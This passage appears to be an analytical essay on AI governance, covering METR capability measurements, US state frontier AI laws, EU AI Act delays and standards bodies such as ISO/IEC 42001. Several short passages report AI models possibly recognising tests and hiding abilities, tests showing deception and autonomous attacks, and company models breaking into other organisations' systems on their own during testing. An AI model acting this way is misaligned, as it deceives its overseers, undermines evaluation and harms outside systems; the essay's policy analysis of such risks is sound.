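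One cause is that some models can complete nearly all the tasks in the tests used to measure them. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR described an early case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the benchmark, which had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person. A regulator with that result would know that Opus 4.6 was very capable, but not whether it could do a day's work or more than a week's.

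METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Open-ended work is harder to score because no computer can check the answer. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results are informative, but each one takes an expert's time, and a testing centre with $10 million a year can't afford many experts.

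How hard it is to increase an AI system's time horizon tenfold also depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a model can go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one fairly easily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder.

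*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the human task times behind METR's estimates. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than the people they are meant to represent, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of ten hours could then be anything from about four to 23 hours. The trend over time was much less sensitive, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

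How much these errors matter depends on the rule. They would be serious for a regulator who wanted to impose a duty on every model above, say, a 20-hour horizon. They matter much less if the regulator wants to know whether a model can break into a particular kind of hospital network, because one successful attempt shows that it can. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool.

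A reassuring result is also weaker evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Recent frontier models sometimes show signs of this, and a model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would at work. A regulator can still act on a bad result. Shortly before the August meeting at the White House, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests in which leading models showed unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks, Gao reported.

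### Inside the developer

Testing a finished model doesn't show how the developer used it before release, or how much AI has sped up the developer's own research. If a company's AI systems are doing much of the work of building their successors, its models could move quickly from one level of danger to the next, and outsiders might not find out until launch.

A METR pilot study has shown that outsiders can learn a good deal about the risk that AI agents used inside frontier AI companies will act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

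An outside review also found weak reasoning in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed it.

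The most ambitious exercise followed in the autumn, when METR spent several months investigating how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of this kind as a threshold, and the company told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version.

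Few readers can check competing claims about frontier AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them.

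This case supports the view that the information exists in one place and that competent outsiders can use it. It also suggests that access will not settle everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. The gap between the company and the public came partly from unequal access to information and partly from uncertainty that they all shared.

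### Transparency laws, audits and whistleblowers

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some of this information. California adopted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027. All three laws use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a model, and tell the state about serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds much the same priorities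 in other countries' rules and in ideas for a federal bill.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

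California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the later law lengthened the reporting deadline, capped the penalties and dropped a duty to disclose details of testing.

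In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 lets developers choose how much to promise. The group points out that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about these risks. A company can also remove a commitment it no longer likes by publishing a new version. On this view, SB 53 reveals what a developer has committed to but gives the state little means of checking whether the developer does it.

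From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The audit covers whether the developer follows its own framework, but not what the model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough, as *Show Your Work* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out. The Center considers this reasonable for now because experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, but it wants developers to publish frameworks concrete enough to audit.

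Even the state doesn't automatically see the auditor's full report. According to Morrison Foerster, the developer keeps the unredacted version and sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Large developers must also send the agency a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries give the agency regular information about a period that release-day reports don't cover, though the developers write them.

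Employees can fill some of the remaining gaps. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system. A whistleblower may know that managers ignored a test result, which no benchmark score would show. But the main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might not qualify, and a lawyer at a firm that uses Tenet would not.

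### Incidents and the definition of harm

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Forlini reported that Anthropic later confirmed its own models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. According to Gao, the AI agents carried out the break-ins on their own during testing by the companies. Most people would expect an incident law to cover events like these.

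The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident probably wouldn't reach them. It has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
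- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The reported break-ins killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. They would count only if the models had also deceived their developers in the way the last part describes, and that part excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

The difficulty in EU law is that it is unclear which incidents developers must report. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but, as the Institute for Law & AI noted, the Act explicitly defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. That definition is much broader than the one in Illinois and includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of fundamental rights. If it also applies to models,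 developers may have to report cases that they would not have to report to any American state. Otherwise, developers and the Office will have to agree on what the duty covers or leave the matter to a court.

A narrow definition has some merit. A small agency that received a report of every bad answer would soon stop reading them, and developers can't see most of what happens to their users anyway. But regulators learn about rare disasters partly from near misses, and the Illinois wording excludes many of these. New York can adjust the details more easily because RAISE lets the regulator write rules. California depends on its legislature to update SB 53's definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

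It will take time to judge what compulsory reporting produces. California's first official summary of incidents under SB 53 is due in 2027, and the Illinois agency will publish its first in 2029. Both will combine reports and remove names, so outsiders may learn how many incidents occurred but not much from any one of them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only in August 2026. For now, the best-known incidents are ones the companies themselves confirmed.

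The state would not learn under any of these laws about the pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice. Illinois will let members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents, but her case falls far below the threshold. Her bank and the police may know about the fraud but not which model the criminal used, while the developer may have a record of the cloned voice without knowing it was used for fraud.

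### How people use the models

The state laws require developers to disclose little about how their models are used. In Illinois, a release report must list a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. But customers often use a general-purpose model in other ways, which its developer can hardly predict.

Developers know more than they have to report. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve. Regulators can learn from such data that people have started using a model for medical questions, or that programmers use it far more than accountants do. But the data are a limited basis for regulation, because the company decides what to count and when to publish, and because a conversation shows what someone asked for but not what they did with the answer. A log could show that a lawyer asked a model to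 check a contract, but not whether she read the result before sending it to her client.

A regulator could demand more detailed records, but that would mean collecting the private conversations of millions of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Counts and random samples would intrude less and would still show how common a particular use is. Neither approach covers downloaded models, whose use may leave no record with any company.

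Deployers are often the better sources of information. Harvey, a legal AI company, sees complaints from law firms, and the firms see which mistakes reach clients. A financial regulator can ask banks how they use AI, and a medical regulator can ask hospitals. Unlike a specialist AI agency, these regulators already inspect the organisations they would be asking. They would still miss sole practitioners, households and anyone breaking the law.

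### What powers and money could fix

Defenders of public regulation can reply that most of these weaknesses result from policy choices that Congress could change. It could raise CAISI's budget eightfold, which would only bring it level with Britain's. It could also require developers to hand over models before release, give testers more than 30 days, and entitle regulators to read unredacted reports. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News.

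This reply is largely right about abilities and developers' conduct. METR's work shows that a capable outside body can investigate a frontier developer in months, and the export controls on Anthropic show that a government can make a company cooperate. A private body would have no natural advantage. METR could investigate Anthropic because the company agreed, on terms that let Anthropic remove evidence from the published report. A public inspector with a legal right of access could insist on better terms, but it would need people as skilled as METR's and would have to compete with the developers to hire them. The AI Office's evaluation unit already has 36 people, but they have several developers to watch.

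More money would pay for longer tasks, more human judges and repeated tests, all of which would reduce the error. Test results would still be hard to interpret, since METR and Anthropic were unsure what to conclude even when they had the evidence.

An agency might keep its findings to itself. CAISI's staff now informally report to a White House office, and some critics told ABC News that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A classified benchmark and unpublished evaluations don't help a hospital decide whether to buy a model. Legislators would have to require publication separately, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

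Legal powers and money help regulators least in learning how AI is used and what harm it does. Inspectors can visit Harvey and a sample of its customers, and a well-funded survey can estimate how many people lose money to AI-assisted fraud, but neither would reveal much of what people at work never write down.

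## Why rules arrive late, and which kinds of rule age badly

A regulator that knew everything it needed to about a model could still act too late. Marchant and other legal scholars describe this as the pacing problem. The British scholar David Collingridge set out a related difficulty in 1980, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can control it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, so many people and companies depend on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive.

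Passing laws faster would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because lawmakers could still act before they had learned which risks matter. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, authorities worried mainly that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

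In other cases, people understand a harm long before the law deals with it. DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, caused an outcry in 2019. The EU's explicit ban on such AI systems took effect only in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* web page.

### Where the time goes

Delay builds up over five stages. Someone has to notice a problem, a legislature has to pass a law, and an agency or standards body has to write the detailed rules. Inspectors then have to detect breaches, and an agency or court has to act on them. A private body could shorten some of these stages much more than others.

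Its advantage is probably greatest in noticing problems. Lawyers who use Tenet every day might realise within a week of an update that it had begun to misstate filing deadlines. An agency might hear about the problem only after several clients had complained.

A private body can skip the legislative stage because its rules bind only those who agree to them. A professional association, for example, could adopt a rule on checking AI output at its next meeting. Much of this time advantage disappears if the rule has to bind companies that don't want it, because binding them usually requires a statute or a powerful customer who insists on the rule.

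The EU left the writing of detailed rules for the AI Act to private standards bodies, and they missed their deadlines. Private bodies ought to be quicker at this stage too, because they escape most of the procedures that government agencies must follow. Dickinson describes how American rulemaking has "ossified", with so many procedures and so much legal risk that agencies avoid updating their rules and issue informal guidance instead.

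An auditor who works inside a developer can detect a breach sooner than an agency that waits for an incident report, if the developer gives the auditor access and the auditor is willing to report what they find. To enforce its rules, a private body can expel a member or withdraw a certificate, perhaps within weeks, but it can't order a product off the market or fine a company that never joined.

Public enforcement can be slow even when a regulator has the power to act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the AI Act. According to its preamble, when a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it intends to do so.

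### How far AI moves while a rule stands

METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much AI can change during these delays. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rule stays in place for T months and the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows during the rule's life by a factor of

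2^(T/d).

A five-year law spans about 17 doublings. The last column of the table shows how much slower growth would be if each doubling took seven months.

| Period | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month audit cycle | 1.7 | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| Yearly audit | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Three-year rule | 10 | 1,000 times | 35 times |
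| Five-year law | 17 | 100,000 times | 380 times |

If this trend continues, each of the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would examine models with horizons ten times longer than the year before. A private auditor who came once a year would have the same problem, so the frequency of audits matters more here than whether the auditor works for the state.

The figures for longer periods are not forecasts. If models could do eight-hour tasks when a five-year law began, the formula implies that they could do tasks of about 400 working years when it ended, and nobody could time a person on such a task. Small errors also compound, so a 10% error in the doubling time would put the five-year growth anywhere between about 36,000 and 370,000 times. ErnestScribbler also notes that the true doubling time could be different if METR used stronger human testers on harder tasks, a possible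 bias that the reanalysis of METR's data could not test.

A longer time horizon doesn't mean a proportionally greater risk. It doesn't even show how long a model can work on its own, as METR (2026) noted in January. A criminal can clone a grandson's voice with only a few minutes of AI work, but a model that does the equivalent of a week's work tidying a company's accounts may endanger nobody. Risk also depends on who has the model, which tools it can use and what safeguards surround it. A law against voice fraud could last through many doublings of the time horizon, while a list of approved hacking tests might become useless within a year because every new model passes them all.

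The trend may not hold, or may hold only for some kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for success. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Rules about such work may age more slowly.

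*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with OpenAI and Google data on real work inside the two companies. The comparison uses the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

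This is a serious challenge to reading METR's trend as a measure of what AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence against METR's own results, because Naam converted scores from a different index of AI ability into time horizons. Critics have also objected that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Even on the slower trend in the table, horizons would become 35 times longer over the life of a three-year rule, so the case for reviewing any rule tied to a particular level of ability doesn't depend on the 3.6-month figure.

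### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The AI Act has gone through most of these stages in public. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What happened or is due to happen |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans on harmful practices begin |
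| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to revise the Act and postpone parts of it |
| 27 July 2026 | The revision enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules begin, and the AI Office can enforce the duties on models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban begins, on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or of children |
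| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than first planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products, 12 months later than first planned |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on them during their negotiations.

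People often cite this episode as an example of the pacing problem, because technology overtook the bill before it became law. But the long negotiation also gave legislators time to learn. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the law would have been designed before ChatGPT existed and would have needed amending almost at once.

The later postponement had different causes. The EU put off the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, score loan applicants or help run infrastructure. These duties had not yet begun, and AI had not made them obsolete. The EU said that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. CEN and CENELEC, the private European bodies responsible for the standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October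 2026.

Politics also played a part. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the Commission's decision to reopen the Act. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned that under the proposals someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it (Euronews, 2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the revision, but she considers the high-risk duties excessive and thinks the revision mostly gave Brussels more time.

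The revision took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated it from a larger package of digital laws and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would apply before the original ones took effect on 2 August. The European Parliament (2026) adopted it on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The rest of the package was still under negotiation after the revision took effect. EU institutions can evidently move quickly when they agree and have a deadline, although much of this revision postponed existing rules.

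As of early December 2026, the EU AI Act's bans, its duties on general-purpose models and most of its transparency rules are in force. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code to help them comply with the transparency rules. A company that uses AI to reject job applicants still has no high-risk duties under the Act, and won't have any until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

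### Numbers and general duties

Rules that name a technical quantity are the most likely to age badly. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training had used more than 10^25 computing operations. Illinois sets its threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. Such thresholds are easy to apply because a start-up can usually tell in an afternoon whether it is close to one.

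However, the amount of computing used to train a model is only a stand-in for danger, and it becomes a poorer one as the technology improves. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, expect definitions that rely on it alone to become obsolete fairly quickly, because models trained with little computing are becoming much more capable and computing is getting cheaper. A fixed threshold can then miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently, and cover ordinary models once computing is cheap enough for many companies to use a lot of it.

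Their main example is SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, a few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it is so far below $100 million that the threshold would have needed changing almost immediately, which would have required another bill.

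Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count and update the definition regularly. They acknowledge two drawbacks. The $100 million threshold was probably there to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them, and they would lose that assurance if an agency could change the threshold. Voters also have less control over an agency than over a legislature.

Updating a computing threshold doesn't help if the law applies it to the wrong kind of thing. The AI Act's strictest duties on developers attach to models, and the AI Office can't change the law to attach them to companies instead. Winter and Bullock point out that it is often unclear whether changing an existing model produces a new one with its own duties. Harvey would face that question over Tenet, which it built on K3, and adjusting the threshold would not resolve it.

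The alternative is a general duty, such as reasonable care, that doesn't specify a technology. Dickinson prefers general law for this reason, because "Fraud is still fraud" whatever tool the criminal uses. Statutes can contain general duties too. The EU's ninth ban applies to any system that foreseeably makes the forbidden images if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The duty therefore becomes stricter as filters improve, without any amendment.

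A general duty leaves companies less certain about how to comply. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output, but a provider can't know in advance which combination will satisfy an inspector. Authorities in two countries might disagree. The duty is particularly unclear for open-weight models, because the preamble says that what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, but doesn't explain what Moonshot should do about copies it cannot recall.

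The high-risk duties show how much this uncertainty can matter. They require companies to manage risks and make systems accurate and robust, in wording broad enough to outlast several generations of models. But companies wanted standards that specified what these duties meant in practice, and the lack of those standards was one reason for the postponement. The broad wording had left the detail to other documents, which can also arrive late and become outdated.

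A law can combine the two approaches. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching duty in the AI Act, and standards bodies can replace an outdated standard without an amendment to the Act. A company can also prove in another way that it meets the duty. This option would protect newcomers with better methods, though a small company may not be able to afford the proof.

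A numerical threshold does less damage when little depends on it. If a computing threshold determines only which developers must report to the government, a mistake results in some unnecessary paperwork or a missing report. A mistake does much more damage if the threshold determines who may release a model.

### Emergency orders, waiting and revision

Governments sometimes act within days. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until late April, when it had made changes the authority accepted. In June 2026, the American government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Neither government needed a new law, because each already had a general power it could apply to AI.

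These orders are strong evidence that regulators can sometimes act in time. They work best against a company that runs its model on its own servers, since no order could recall downloaded copies of K3. Emergency orders are also better at stopping an activity than at specifying how a company may resume it. The senators who wrote to the White House about Anthropic complained about this.

Winter and Bullock add that an emergency response depends on earlier preparation. Agencies with different expertise need secure ways to share information, and nobody can set these up at short notice. A government that already understands the technology can also respond less harshly, because it has more choices than banning a product or doing nothing.

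Waiting can also be rational. Winter and Bullock argue that the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better than its attempt to regulate home taping in advance. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy rules on AI for now and spend almost without limit on the staff, information and legal powers they would need to act later. They want this work to begin immediately because hiring experts and building secure testing facilities takes years.

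Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser warn that inaction also shapes society, and compare waiting for certainty about AI to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. Waiting is easiest to justify when the harm in the meantime is small or reversible and the government will still be able to act once it has learned more. A chatbot that gives clumsy advice may meet both conditions, since its developer can update it for everyone. An open-weight model with a dangerous ability meets neither, because the model becomes much harder to control as soon as it is released.

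Politics can stop even modest preparation. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

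A legislature can also act early and expect to revise the law. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call the choice between premature rules and dangerous inaction a fallacy, because it assumes that governments get only one attempt. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a developer might have to protect its model's weights against theft by foreign governments once the model could break into a hospital network in tests. The legislature wouldn't need to predict when that would happen, but it would need a reliable test. If the model failed because the testers used the wrong prompt, the developer would escape the duty.

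The EU's 2026 revision of the AI Act corrected a definition of "safety component" that had been too unclear for companies to tell whether their systems were high-risk. It also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, after companies reported that it did not suit every kind of business. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want adjustments like these, but they concede that legislatures tend to leave rules alone because agreement was so hard to reach the first time.

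Dickinson would be more sceptical. He argues that large technology companies have much more influence over technical legislation than the scattered public that bears its costs. If so, each revision gives those companies another chance to shape the rules. Even laws aimed at large companies can hurt small ones. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. Dickinson wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general", with judges adapting old principles to new cases.

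Judges can do this well for frauds and faulty products, which produce a steady supply of cases. But they normally have to wait until someone has suffered harm and sued, so they learn slowly about new dangers and may learn about a catastrophe only after it has happened.

Frequent revision can also discourage companies from preparing for rules. Companies that prepared for the AI Act's original deadline of August 2026 spent money that less diligent competitors could wait another 16 months to spend. If companies expect the December 2027 deadline to move too, fewer will be ready for it, which will become an argument for delaying it again.

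## Technical standards: who writes them and what gives them force

Technical standards already govern the wiring of plugs, the testing of crash helmets and much of the internet and the mobile phone network. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards are also the best realistic option for AI. They find that standards bodies, though not necessarily ideal, are better informed, quicker to adapt and better able to operate across borders than governments as they actually work. The history of one AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a good test of the claims about speed and knowledge.

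### The making of ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations of any size manage the AI they develop or use. According to ISO (2023), an organisation must set policies and objectives for AI, put processes in place to achieve them, check the results and keep improving. The standard doesn't address particular AI applications in detail. Harvey could therefore comply with it even if Tenet misstated filing deadlines, provided that Harvey had a proper process for finding and correcting such mistakes.

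SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), a committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2018, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution. Companies have no vote, but their employees can take part as experts. When work on the standard had just begun, 31 countries had a vote, according to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020). Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 voting countries, another 26 observing and more than 800 experts. SC 42 is only loosely a private body, because some of its members, like the American one, are private organisations and others, like the Chinese one, are government agencies.

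ISO describes six stages between a proposal and a published standard. SC 42 first had to study whether a management standard for AI was worth writing. The dates in the table come from the committee's 2020 plan, its *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021), a last call for comments on the AI Standards Hub, the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) and a notice from METI, Japan's economy ministry.

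| Stage | What has to happen | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | An advisory group examines the case for a standard | October 2019, with a report due in April 2020 |
| Proposal | A majority of voting countries agree, and at least five offer experts | Complete by September 2020 |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Complete by September 2021 |
| Committee | Voting countries comment and vote on the draft | Under way in September 2021 |
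| Enquiry | All ISO members comment and vote over three months | British comments closed on 2 January 2023 |
| Approval | All ISO members vote yes or no over two months | Final draft dated 22 September 2023 |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard | 18 December 2023 |

Standards bodies aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any important group. At the enquiry and approval stages, two-thirds of the committee's voting countries must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against. If all 49 countries voted and no other ISO member did, a standard could pass with 12 of them opposed. The committee can also start work over a large country's objection, as it did in October 2024 when it moved ahead with a proposed project on machine learning although the United States objected and Brazil abstained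 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 resolutions, 2024).

### Whether private bodies are quicker

SC 42 took more than four years to produce the standard ISO/IEC 42001, counting from the first study, and at least three years and three months counting from the project's approval. The EU took three years and three months to bring the AI Act from proposal into force.

ChatGPT came out about a month before the British comment period on SC 42's draft standard closed. This did the standard little harm, because advice on how to manage AI doesn't depend much on what the latest model can do. But SC 42 avoided the pacing problem partly by leaving out the detailed technical knowledge that is supposed to be a private body's advantage.

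The four ballots take about ten months if every draft passes at the first attempt. Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course for people who work on standards, gives ISO's normal timetable as up to 36 months, or as little as nine months for a committee that goes straight to the enquiry stage. Most of the time not spent on voting goes on writing drafts and answering comments. ISO has to get dozens of countries to agree, though it doesn't have to follow American rulemaking procedures or worry that a court will strike down its standard.

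According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, complained that ISO/IEC's standard on AI risk management had taken four to five years, which he said was far too long. The committee's records are consistent with his estimate. The standard had an editor by January 2019, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) still listed it as a current project in September 2022. Meserole isn't neutral, since the Forum is an alliance of frontier developers that produces its own guidance on good practice.

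Industry consortia can be much quicker because fewer parties have to agree. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group led by technology and media companies, writes standards for certifying where images and recordings came from. It formed in February 2021 and published the first version of its standard in January 2022. Mueller and Yoo point out that such groups can start work without needing legal authority to act. But this consortium had a fairly narrow technical task, and a group deciding how companies should manage every risk from AI would have more to argue about.

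A public agency has also been quicker than SC 42. In July 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it published 18 months later, in January 2023. NIST had an easier job because it could settle the text itself after hearing the comments and was writing guidance, not requirements for auditors to certify. American organisations now rely on NIST's work in the absence of a general federal law on AI, according to White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. These cases suggest that speed depends more on how many parties have to agree, and how much they have to agree on, than on whether the body is public or private.

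Moving early can also produce a bad standard. Mueller and Yoo describe how ISO and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s to set standards for how computers exchange data. ISO, with the support of many governments, planned a set of standards in advance, while the IETF preferred to approve designs that already worked. ISO's design proved too complicated, and the IETF's became the basis of the internet. But the IETF was too slow for Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, who left in the mid-1990s with several browser developers to found the World Wide Web Consortium.

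Competition between standards bodies worked well in these cases because users could easily tell when a network standard failed. Their messages didn't arrive, or their pages didn't load. A weak AI safety standard could seem successful for years because the accident it should have prevented hadn't happened yet. Competition is therefore less likely to eliminate bad safety standards than bad network standards.

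SC 42's 2025 plan, which came almost three years after ChatGPT's release, lists the risks of generative AI and the reporting of AI incidents among its new areas of work. One working group expected to spend the next three years identifying possible projects on AI agents. If METR's trend continued, models' time horizons would grow a thousandfold in that time, possibly before the group had started to write anything.

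### The missing European standards

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are responsible for the standards whose delay helped to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed both of their 2025 deadlines and had published only one standard by October 2026.

Even adopting a finished text can take months. A project to turn 42001 into a European standard began on 4 September 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a record from the German standards body. Slovenia published its version eight months later, on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026). The EU took about as long to revise the AI Act.

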